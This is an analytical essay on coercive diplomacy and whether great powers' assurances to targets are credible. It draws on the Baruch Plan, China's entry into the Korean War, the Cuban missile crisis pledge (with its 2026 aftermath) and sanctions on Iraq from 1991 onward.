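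These methods could plausibly work. A third party can object if the coercer comes back for more, and a target that concedes in steps can stop if the coercer cheats. But the 56 percent success rate does not show that these methods caused targets to comply. Some targets may have given in without trusting the coercer, because refusing would have been much worse. Coalitions can also backfire, as the French one did at Fort William Henry. If great powers have needed such methods, their promises alone were presumably not enough.

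Haun's success rate is also higher than Sechser's partly because Haun counted partial successes and cases in which the coercer used a fair amount of force short of a major war. With a stricter limit on force, his rate falls to roughly 40 percent. Haun compared his cases with 66 similar ones from Sechser's earlier research and found that only 20 appeared in both lists. The two men scored 16 of those 20 the same way.

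Any list of past threats is likely to contain too many hard cases, because strong states often get what they want without threatening anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side gives way after a quiet request. The powerful state makes threats in the other 40, and 15 succeed. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 38 percent, even though the state got its way in 75 of the 100 disputes.

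Selection can also make coercion look easier than it is. In Haun's data, great powers demanded a change of regime in ten crises and succeeded in nine, even though this ought to be among the hardest demands to accept. In six of the ten, the target had no means of resisting. Haun infers that great powers tend to use coercion to change a regime only when they expect it to work, and otherwise invade.

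Some threats were never meant to succeed. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is the classic example, since Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would refuse and give them a reason for war. Sechser keeps such threats in his dataset because their insincerity may be obvious only in hindsight. These threats lower the success rate, and a target that detects one is right to disbelieve the coercer's assurance, whatever the coercer's strength.

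Misperception is harder to measure. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that America's adversaries often misjudge its capabilities or its resolve. Coercers can misjudge their targets just as badly. Sechser excluded vague demands from his dataset, so probably few of the targets in it misunderstood what the coercer wanted, but the dataset does not record whether they believed the threat or expected another demand to follow. To learn that, researchers have to look at what leaders said and wrote during particular crises.

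## The American atomic monopoly, the Baruch Plan and Korea, 1945 to 1950

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders often promised not to abuse that advantage. West European governments mostly believed them, while the Soviet and Chinese governments mostly did not. American superiority alone cannot explain this difference, because France was much weaker than the Soviet Union but less suspicious.

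### The Baruch Plan

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb program, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. After that, they thought, only international agreements could provide security. Their thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

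The financier Bernard Baruch turned the report into a formal American proposal and put punishment at its center. His speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out roughly this order of steps:

1. Governments would sign a treaty creating an International Atomic Development Authority. The treaty would fix penalties for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants.
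2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. It would run every plant that could make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and would inspect and license other atomic work. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives.
4. Once these controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its remaining technical knowledge.

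Five great powers can each veto decisions in the UN Security Council. The Baruch Plan would have barred them from using that veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

The plan offered the Soviet Union some protection against American bad faith. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, and its charter would set out the stages, or at least how to move from one to the next. But Baruch gave no date for the last stage, and he made American participation subject to the country's "constitutional processes", which left the Senate free to reject the treaty.

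Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Under Gromyko's draft, governments would have three months to destroy their stocks, but there was little detail on how anyone would check that they had.

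### Who had to go first

The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits, open its laboratories and give up its veto while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then declared the controls inadequate, the Soviet Union would have lost its own chance of a bomb and shown American planners what to attack. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first, which would have required the United States to scrap its bombs within months and rely on Moscow's word that it was not building any.

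Baruch saw this problem from the American side. Before a country gives up a winning weapon, he said, "it must have more than words to reassure it." The Soviet Union could have asked for the same reassurance before giving up its best chance of matching that weapon.

Baruch's ban on vetoes raised a related problem. On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted its first report, which included the ban, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko objects that removing the veto would violate the United Nations Charter. The vote suggests a more practical reason for concern. If a similar majority decided who had broken the treaty, the Soviet Union could comply and still be punished, with only Poland on its side.

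A different order of steps might not have won Soviet agreement. The plan gave Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, a good reason to refuse, but they may have refused for a different reason. The Soviet bomb program was already under way, and documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that the two men followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

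No order of steps could have made the United States and the Soviet Union equal, because the United States would still have had the people who knew how to build bombs after destroying the ones it had. If the agreement collapsed, it could probably have rearmed first.

### What the monopoly won from Moscow

Baruch threatened states that broke the treaty, not those that declined to sign it, so his proposal was not itself a coercive demand. The monopoly also backed American diplomacy more generally, but it is hard to find a large Soviet concession that resulted from it. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

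The two most promising cases of atomic coercion are ambiguous. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946, and President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised Moscow an oil concession and complained to the United Nations. In 1948, after Stalin blocked the land routes to West Berlin, Truman sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have made him more cautious about starting a war, which would count as a success for deterrence. But it did not make him abandon the blockade at first, and by the time he did, the airlift had shown that West Berlin could hold out.

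Doubts about the American threat may explain this record as well as doubts about American assurances do. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and Soviet forces might have overrun much of Western Europe before those bombs could decide a war. The monopoly therefore gave the United States less superiority than the term suggests, and it is an imperfect test of what happens when one state can impose its will on another.

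### How a dominant state might bind itself

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best-known account of how a dominant state can make its restraint believable. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the strongest state after a major war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or accept limits on its power in return for lasting cooperation. The last option can appeal even to a selfish government, because the state's lead will probably shrink, but the institutions it sets up while strong may outlast that lead.

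Weaker states fear that the leading state will either dominate or abandon them. In Ikenberry's account, institutions can ease both fears by committing the leading state to stay involved and giving its partners a say in what it does. Leaving also becomes harder over time, as governments and businesses on all sides come to depend on the arrangements. He thinks democracies can make such bargains more easily because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

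The United States did much of this in Western Europe. Under the Marshall Plan, it asked aid recipients to work out a joint recovery program instead of giving each one instructions. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed it to defend its members, and every member had a seat on the alliance's council. Britain and France had pressed for that commitment, and they feared American withdrawal more than American domination. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11* (Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues, 2012), the historian Gregg Brazinsky cites John Lewis Gaddis's argument that America's democratic culture led it to treat its allies very differently from how the Soviet Union treated its own. Brazinsky suggests that the American side had relatively more trust from the start.

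A secure leading state may also have less reason to break its promises. It has less to fear from a state that has complied, so it has less need to weaken that state further. It may also have less to gain from taking more, because it already benefits from the existing order, which a war could upset.

This argument fits the earlier arithmetic, in which power raised the chance that a coercer would punish a target that complied. That chance depends on whether the coercer could get away with breaking its promise and whether it would want to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state facing an equal could get away with it 30 percent of the time and would want to 60 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of a broken promise is 18 percent. A dominant state might get away with it 90 percent of the time, but if it wanted to only 10 percent of the time, the chance would be 9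 percent. If it wanted to 20 percent of the time, the two states would be equally trustworthy. Dominance makes a state more trustworthy only if it reduces the temptation by a larger factor than it increases the opportunity.

### Why the European case is hard to generalize

The governments that trusted the United States were allies seeking a guarantee of defense, not targets of its threats. West European leaders also had Soviet armies nearby, so they had good reason to accept American protection even if they doubted American restraint. Their acceptance is weaker evidence of trust than it would have been if they could have refused safely.

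Institutions also restrain a leading state mainly in its dealings with their members. The Soviet Union had no voice in the alliance that gave France a say in American policy, and Moscow probably saw that alliance as a larger coalition against it. But both powers belonged to the United Nations, and either could block action by the Security Council. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up part of its voice in the one major security institution the two shared. By Ikenberry's reasoning, this was a poor way to make American restraint believable.

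The claim that a secure leading state has little to fear also assumes that the state expects to stay secure. Bush and Conant expected the American lead to be short, and a government in that position might be tempted to use its advantage before losing it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had the monopoly, which is evidence of restraint. But Stalin could not have known in 1946 that it would hold back, and his government, which had no say in American decisions, had less chance than Britain or France to find out.

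### Korea, October 1950

Soon after war broke out in Korea, Beijing had reason to doubt American promises. In January 1950, Truman had announced that the United States would not get involved in China's civil war. On June 27, two days after North Korea invaded the South, he sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait, which kept the Communists from attacking the Nationalists on Taiwan. The invasion had given Truman a new reason to act, but from Beijing's point of view, he had broken his promise in less than six months.

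In September, American-led United Nations forces landed at Incheon and drove the North Korean army back. Washington wanted to occupy the North without bringing China into the war, so it limited the advance and let Britain pass on reassurances through India. The historian Donggil Kim reconstructs the exchange from Chinese and Russian archives in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016). On September 27, a British diplomat told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the United States did not want its forces next to the Chinese border. On October 6, the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, told Nehru that only Korean troops would be stationed near the border.

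| October 1950 | American and allied actions | Chinese actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | Mao drafts a telegram promising Stalin troops, then tells the Soviet ambassador that China should wait |
| 3 | | Premier Zhou Enlai warns, through India's ambassador, that China will enter the war if UN forces cross the 38th parallel |
| 4–5 | Secretary of State Dean Acheson calls the warning probably a bluff | The Politburo decides to send troops, counting on Soviet air support |
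| 7 | The UN General Assembly approves operations in the North, and US forces cross the parallel | |
| 10 | Bevin's message reaches Beijing | |
| 12 | | Mao agrees not to send troops, after Stalin says air support will take at least two months |
| 13 | | The Politburo decides to send them anyway |
| 19 | General Douglas MacArthur sets a new limit for non-Korean troops, closer to the border | Chinese troops enter Korea |
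| 24 | MacArthur removes all limits on the advance | |

Thomas Christensen, a political scientist, argued in 1992 from Mao's telegrams that the crossing persuaded Mao of America's aggressive intent and led him to dismiss its later promises. Cebul and colleagues quote Christensen's conclusion that Mao now thought war inevitable, "regardless of the details of subsequent American coercive diplomacy."

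The telegrams give this reading some support. In his draft of October 2, Mao wrote that the Americans would become less restrained if they occupied all of Korea. On October 14, he told Zhou that if the enemy held Pyongyang and Wonsan and advanced no further for six months, Chinese troops would not attack those cities. He would reconsider after that, once his army had better equipment. An American halt at that point might therefore only have delayed a Chinese attack.

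But Mao probably did not reach a firm conclusion on the day of the crossing. Kim's evidence shows that Mao never sent the draft of October 2, though some earlier historians believed he had. He wrote it five days before American troops crossed. On October 12, with those troops already in the North, he twice agreed not to intervene. He may have thought war inevitable and still preferred to postpone it. In that case, Soviet help mattered to the timing at least as much as any American promise.

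### What Mao wanted

Historians disagree about why Mao intervened in Korea, and their explanations imply different limits on what a better American assurance could have achieved. In 1960 Allen Whiting argued that China intervened reluctantly, to protect its border. If so, stopping at the 38th parallel might well have kept it out. In a 1994 book, Chen Jian gave more weight to Mao's wish to promote revolution at home and abroad, which no promise about the border could have satisfied. In Xia and colleagues' roundtable, Chen adds that each side in the Cold War wanted to destroy the foundations of the other's legitimacy, which made coercive diplomacy much harder. Shen Zhihua thinks Mao ultimately wanted Soviet protection and economic aid, neither of which Washington could easily have replaced.

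In *New insights into Mao's initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention* (2016), Kim argues that Mao's main concern was the survival of the new Communist government, and that his decision did not hinge on whether American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Mao had already been eager to send troops in July and August, while North Korea was winning. Rumors of an American invasion and of Chiang Kai-shek's return had set off bank withdrawals and panic buying in Chinese cities, and a quick North Korean victory would have calmed the panic. Mao's enthusiasm faded after the Incheon landing, when intervention became far more dangerous.

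Kim still treats the crossing of the 38th parallel as an important reason for China's intervention. By late September, Chinese leaders were hoping to keep UN forces south of the parallel by talks or threats. Kim gives three reasons for the Politburo's vote on October 5, listing the decision to cross first, followed by Washington's disregard of Zhou's warning and pressure from Stalin. Acheson had said that hesitating would be riskier than going ahead. American strength made it easier to dismiss a weaker state's warning, and doing so gave China more reason to think that the advance would not stop.

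Kim argues that China made its final decision to intervene on October 13 because the commander Peng Dehuai persuaded the Politburo that UN forces would halt around Pyongyang and Wonsan if Chinese troops appeared in the mountains to the north. China could then gain a buffer zone and six months to rearm without a fight. Peng had some grounds for this, because MacArthur had ordered non-Korean troops to stay well short of the border, and the Chinese knew roughly where the limit was. On this reading, Chinese leaders partly believed in American restraint, and that belief encouraged them to intervene because it made intervention look low-risk.

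The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Kim infers what Peng knew from Peng's meeting with a North Korean envoy the day before. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (October 13, 1950), Mao wrote that his army could begin by attacking South Korean troops, so he was not relying on avoiding battle altogether. China still went ahead after Peng learned on October 19 that MacArthur had moved the limit north.

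Whatever Mao believed, the assurance turned out to be unreliable. MacArthur dropped the last restriction two weeks after Bevin's message reached Beijing, and before he knew that China had entered the war in force. The American government may have meant what it told the British, but it had left much of the decision about where to stop to MacArthur, who wanted to keep going.

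## Cuba, 1962: a pledge not to invade

In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy offered in return not to invade the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. The crisis is the clearest well-known example of a compellent demand paired with an assurance.

Khrushchev had reason to want the promise. In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Soon afterward, the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed using American forces instead. Their plan is printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

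### The balance and the threat

At the peak of the crisis, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 500 (Kristensen and Norris, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). Only about 42 missiles on Soviet soil could reach the United States (Norris 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*), and some 160 Soviet bombers would have had to get past American and Canadian air defenses. The missiles in Cuba could hit Washington, but only six to eight were operational by October 28.

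One large Soviet warhead on an American city could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The Soviet Union also had more than 550 shorter-range missiles, many of them probably aimed at Western Europe. The United States could have devastated the Soviet Union, but it could not count on escaping retaliation.

On October 22, Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, against ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He would lift it only after the Soviet Union had dismantled and withdrawn the offensive weapons already there under United Nations supervision. The blockade could not remove those weapons, so Kennedy also needed the threat of an attack. By October 27, as TIME recounts, 180,000 troops stood ready in southeastern ports. The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack within 36 hours, starting with 1,080 air sorties on the first day.

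They did not know that the Soviet Union already had 158 nuclear warheads on the island. Nearly 100 were for short-range weapons, which Kristensen and Norris think Soviet troops would most likely have used against an invasion.

### The exchange of letters

Khrushchev had settled on the outline of a deal before Washington offered one. On October 25, he told the Soviet leadership that they might have to dismantle the missiles and should ask for a guarantee that the Americans would not attack Cuba, according to meeting notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (*Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol*, 1962). He expected this to save Cuba for two or three more years, and said the missiles could go back later if necessary.

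In his letter of October 26, 1962, Khrushchev asked the United States to promise not to invade Cuba or support anyone else who intended to. In return, he offered a rather vague assurance that the question of armaments would disappear. Kennedy's earlier denial of any plan to invade had not reassured him, and he reminded Kennedy that it had come with open sympathy for exiles who wanted to overthrow Castro.

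The next day, October 27, 1962, Khrushchev broadcast a second letter on the radio, in which he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. He proposed that both governments make their promises in the Security Council and that inspectors check the withdrawals.

Kennedy's reply of October 27, 1962, which the White House released to the press, accepted most of Khrushchev's first letter and set aside the demand about missiles in Turkey. The Soviet Union had to stop work on the bases at once and make the weapons inoperable, then remove them under UN supervision and agree not to bring them back. The United States would end the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba", but only once the UN had adequate arrangements in place to ensure that the Soviet Union kept its commitments.

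That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable of October 27, 1962, Kennedy said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary, and asked for an answer the next day. When Dobrynin brought up Turkey, Kennedy said that the Jupiter missiles there could be gone in four or five months, but that the president could say nothing about it in public.

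On October 28, Khrushchev announced that he was dismantling the missiles and wrote that he regarded Kennedy's statement "with respect and trust". Kennedy answered that he considered their two letters "firm undertakings".

| American promise | Form | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the quarantine | Published letter | UN arrangements for removing the weapons | Kennedy ended it on November 20, without UN inspection in Cuba |
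| Not invade Cuba | Published letter | The same, with safeguards against the weapons' return | The two governments never signed an agreement, but the United States did not invade |
| Remove the Jupiters from Turkey | Spoken, in secret | Soviet silence | The United States removed them by April 1963 |

### What moved Khrushchev

The Jupiter promise probably came too late to cause Khrushchev's decision. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes for October 28 begin with an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked and an agreement to dismantle the missiles. Khrushchev then dictated his letter to Kennedy, and Dobrynin's report of his meeting appears only later in the session. The notes are short and may not follow the order of events exactly, but they suggest that the promise helped Khrushchev defend a choice he had already made. In his memoirs he called it symbolic, because the Jupiters were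 obsolete.

American officials long denied that the Jupiter missiles were part of a bargain. The National Security Archive reproduces accounts by Secretary of State Dean Rusk and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, who described the message about the missiles as information about Kennedy's existing plans. But in 1989 Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had explicitly described the missiles as part of the deal, and that he had edited this out before publication.

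It is harder to judge how much the pledge not to invade influenced Khrushchev compared with the threat. On October 27, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he doubted that the Americans would attack and thought the Soviet side would win if it got their bases out of Turkey and Pakistan. The next day he accepted Kennedy's offer without waiting to settle the Turkish question. By then he had the offer in writing, but a Soviet crew had also shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and Castro had urged him to use nuclear weapons if the United States invaded. The danger of war seems to explain his speed better than the written offer does. The pledge, which he had wanted since at least October 25, gave him something to show for the retreat.

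In an estimate in the State Department's records of the crisis, American analysts had written that Soviet leaders might offer to dismantle the bases for a concession that saved some face if they thought an attack was almost unavoidable. But the analysts found it hard to see how Moscow would manage the timing.

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the bases, the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" hit back somewhere in Europe, and millions would die. This was an odd threat because it made an American attack look less likely, as Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein point out in a passage from *We All Lost the Cold War* that the National Security Archive reprints. They think Kennedy was looking for cooperation, and that the mixture of threat and concession worked where "compellence alone might have failed."

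His words can also be read as a threat of a war that might start without the president choosing it. He said that shooting over Cuba could start a chain reaction, and that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". This raises the assurance dilemma, because a president who may not control his generals is harder to trust. In this case, though, removing the missiles would also take away the generals' best argument for attacking.

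### Why the pledge was believable enough

Khrushchev did not need to trust Kennedy very much, because he already thought an invasion unlikely and hoped to protect Cuba for only a few years. A promise that somewhat reduced a moderate risk could be worth having even if he expected a later president to break it.

The pledge was public, so breaking it would have embarrassed Kennedy in front of other governments. But Khrushchev did not think a published letter was enough. He had asked for a declaration in the Security Council, and in December he was still asking Kennedy to register both sides' commitments with the United Nations, but he got neither.

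The United States kept the Jupiter promise even though it was secret. Dobrynin reported that on October 30 Robert Kennedy handed back a letter in which Khrushchev had written down the understanding, saying it could ruin his own career if it ever surfaced. Kennedy offered his word instead. He added that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to Khrushchev, to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. He was appealing to a record of keeping bargains, but the record he cited was one modest promise. Secrecy may also have helped, because Moscow could hurt the Kennedys by revealing the deal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* documents that the president told his predecessors Eisenhower and Truman he had rejected a deal over Turkey. A Soviet leak would have contradicted him, although without a letter he could have denied it.

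The possibility of Soviet retaliation probably did more to make the pledge believable. Unlike Czechoslovakia in 1938, the Soviet Union kept the means to resist another demand. Khrushchev gave up a small part of his arsenal and told his colleagues on October 25 that they could still strike the United States from Soviet territory.

This protected the Soviet Union better than it protected Cuba. Khrushchev told the same meeting that the future depended on the Soviet Union, not on Cuba. So once the missiles had gone, an American president might have doubted that Moscow would start a nuclear war over Cuba. Robert Kennedy had expected retaliation partly because bombing the bases might kill Soviet specialists. Some Soviet troops stayed in Cuba after the crisis, so an invasion would still have carried some of that risk.

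Washington also gave up little by keeping the promise, because an invasion would have brought heavy American casualties. In early November the Pentagon expected 18,500 in the first ten days, even if nobody used nuclear weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, a record of the debates among Kennedy's advisers, describe the exchange of the missiles for a pledge as a favorable deal for Washington.

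But the Joint Chiefs had wanted to invade, so at least part of the US government saw the pledge as a concession. An invasion would also presumably become less dangerous for the United States as Soviet forces left. This created a commitment problem, though Cuba's large, Soviet-equipped conventional army made it less severe.

### After the missiles left

Washington soon insisted that Khrushchev also remove 42 Il-28 bombers, which must have looked to him like a further demand, and Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until he agreed. Kennedy's letter had covered every weapon in Cuba "capable of offensive use", so Americans could say that the bombers had been part of the bargain all along. Khrushchev gave them up. He also withdrew the short-range nuclear weapons, which the Americans did not know about, partly because Soviet officials had come to doubt that Castro would handle them responsibly.

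Khrushchev complained in a letter of December 11, excerpted in a memo in the State Department's published records, that the two sides' promises were unequal. His government had removed its weapons ahead of time and in plain view, but the Americans could not prove that they had kept their side because their commitment was long-term. He hoped it would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy's reply three days later added a condition that his letter of October 27 had not mentioned, that Cuba must not commit aggression against other countries in the hemisphere.

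The pledge was meant to protect Castro, but Khrushchev accepted it without consulting him. Castro demanded much more: an end to the embargo, subversion, exile raids and American overflights, and the return of the naval base at Guantánamo. He also refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so the two powers never met Kennedy's condition of UN verification. Kennedy announced on November 2 that the United States would rely on measures such as aerial surveillance until an equally good international method was available.

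Washington could therefore easily argue that the pledge had never come into force. The State Department memo calls the understanding "an implicit one, which was never formally buttoned down," and notes that both sides had acted as if it existed.

American covert operations against Cuba continued for decades. Khrushchev had asked the United States not to support other invaders or interfere in Cuba's internal affairs, but Kennedy's letter promised only assurances against an invasion. Sabotage therefore did not clearly break Kennedy's promise, though it left Castro less secure than he would have been under Khrushchev's terms.

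In August 1970 Soviet diplomats asked whether the understanding still held, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, confirmed that it did. Within weeks, the Nixon administration was invoking it against a submarine base the Soviets were building at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. The understanding had become useful to Washington as a limit on Soviet weapons in the Caribbean, so the United States had its own reason to keep the pledge.

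### The pledge in 2026

That reason weakened when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In January 2026 the United States deposed Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, whose cheap oil had supported the Cuban economy. President Trump then blockaded Cuba and threatened to "take" it while pressing for a deal, as GZERO Media reported in *Can Cuba continue to hold off the US*. In September, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, urged the United States to lift the blockade, but Russia no longer had missiles in Cuba to bargain with.

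American threats continued through the autumn. On October 23, Trump told a rally in Florida that warships returning from the war with Iran could stop in Cuba on the way (PBS News, *Trump at GOP rally in Florida revives idea of military intervention*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly urged Cubans who wanted change to work with the CIA, and the Cuban government ridiculed the appeal, IBTimes UK reported. In November, Trump said he wanted to "get Cuba done" before leaving office in 2029, and the Cuban government was preparing its defenses, according to Fonseca's *Trump Puts a Timeline on Cuba Action* (2026).

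The Ron Paul Institute's *Will Trump Break JFK's Agreement on Cuba?* (2026) raised the 1962 pledge in June, but neither Washington nor Havana seems to have emphasized it. By mid-November the United States had not invaded. A blockade does not break a promise not to invade, although Kennedy also publicly offered to end the 1962 blockade. If Trump ordered an invasion, the Cuban government could complain that he had broken an American promise, but Kennedy made that promise to Moscow.

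## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: compliance that brought no relief

After the Gulf War ended in February 1991, Iraq had no way to hold the United States to a bargain, and no nuclear ally to do it for them. The UN Security Council had cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the embargo stayed in place after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Before the invasion, Pauly notes, Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Since the coercers were already punishing Iraq, its government had to judge whether giving up its weapons would make them stop.

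### The bargain of April 1991

The Security Council set out its terms on April 3, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It also had to give up its nuclear weapons program, declare everything within fifteen days and accept long-term monitoring. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would carry out most of the inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle the nuclear ones.

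In return, the UN Security Council promised in paragraph 22 that the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a fund for war damages and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council made a looser promise about the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which it would review every sixty days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions. The arms embargo would continue until the Council decided otherwise. Iraq's National Assembly accepted the resolution on April 6, and the Council then confirmed that a formal cease-fire was in effect.

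The sanctions had no end date and would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so a single veto could keep them in place indefinitely. In May, according to Global Policy Forum, the British prime minister, John Major, said that Britain would use its veto for as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power.

On May 20, 1991, President George H. W. Bush said the United States would be willing to lift sanctions only if Iraq complied with every provision of the UN resolutions. When a reporter asked whether that could happen with Saddam still in power, Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam ruled (*The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*, 1991). Two days later, Secretary of State James Baker told Congress much the same. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991) noted in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* that this position went beyond the terms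 of the cease-fire.

Later American officials described the conditions in different ways. The table draws on MEES's *Sanctions Will Be Maintained as Long as Saddam Is in Power* (1992), the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Iraq Sanctions*, Albright's *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997) and the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

| Date | Speaker | Stated condition for relief |
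|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | Edward Djerejian, assistant secretary of state | Saddam's removal from power |
| January 13, 1993 | Bill Clinton, president-elect | A change in Saddam's behavior |
| January 14, 1993 | Clinton | No difference from Bush's policy |
| January 12, 1995 | Madeleine Albright, ambassador to the UN | Compliance with all outstanding obligations |
| March 26, 1997 | Albright, secretary of state | Compliance with every resolution, as proof of peaceful intentions |
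| February 1998 | James Rubin, State Department spokesman | Compliance with all relevant resolutions, including an account of 600 missing Kuwaitis |

In her 1997 speech, Albright explicitly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. She said that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful", which made her condition impossible for him to meet. She also offered to talk to a "successor regime". The next day Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, protested to the Security Council, quoting paragraph 22 against her in his *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997).

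Hamdoon had a good case on oil. Albright's broad test resembled the test for allowing sales of goods to Iraq, but paragraph 22 did not make oil exports depend on Iraq's intentions or its treatment of missing Kuwaitis. The United States technically never broke the promise in paragraph 22, because the Council never agreed that Iraq had disarmed, but it had told Iraq in advance that disarmament would not be enough.

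### What Iraq destroyed and what it hid

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and questioned captured officials. Its report, *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), concludes that Iraq lost essentially all its weapons of mass destruction capability in 1991. Coalition bombing had wrecked much of it, including the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, and Iraq then destroyed most of what was left. It hid some missile equipment until late 1991, then gave that up too, hoping for a quick end to sanctions. The investigators found no evidence that it kept any Scud-type missiles after that.

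Iraq did much of its disarming in secret. Just after the war, Saddam ordered scientists to resume work on enriching uranium, but he soon changed his mind because he feared another attack. That spring his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programs, told the scientist drafting Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only activities that were already known. Iraq then destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved it had done so. Disarming this way violated the UN resolution, which required international supervision.

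Iraqi officials also obstructed the inspectors. In September 1991 they tried to stop a team from leaving a site with documents about the nuclear weapons program. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons program only in July 1995, and even then denied putting any of the agents into weapons. On August 7 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. The government packed documents from the weapons programs into boxes, drove them to Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

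In a 2004 review that Pauly cites, the CIA judged that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, it made matters worse for Iraq because the documents revealed biological warheads that the UN had not suspected, and convinced Western analysts that Iraq admitted things only when caught. In the same review, Time reported, the CIA conceded that Iraq's record of cheating had made its later claims hard to accept at face value.

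Even a sincere coercer could not have reliably kept a promise to spare Iraq if it disarmed, because it was hard to tell whether Iraq had done so. Iraq bore much of the blame for that, since it had destroyed the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coercer always punishes a state it thinks is armed and never punishes one it thinks has disarmed. If it mistakes a disarmed state for an armed one 80 percent of the time, a state that complies still faces an 80 percent chance of punishment.

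### What Saddam and his ministers concluded

Saddam often taped his meetings, and American forces captured many of the recordings. They are better evidence of his reasoning than the Iraq Survey Group's later interrogations, because the prisoners feared prosecution. But his ministers were afraid of him, so their agreement on tape may not mean much.

In August 1991, four months after Resolution 687, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up all his forbidden weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was exaggerating, since Iraq was still hiding missile equipment. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term UN monitoring after two years of objections. The CIA later judged that Iraq had hoped sanctions would end immediately, but they did not. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait and told his advisers that the aim was to get sanctions lifted. He then backed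 down.

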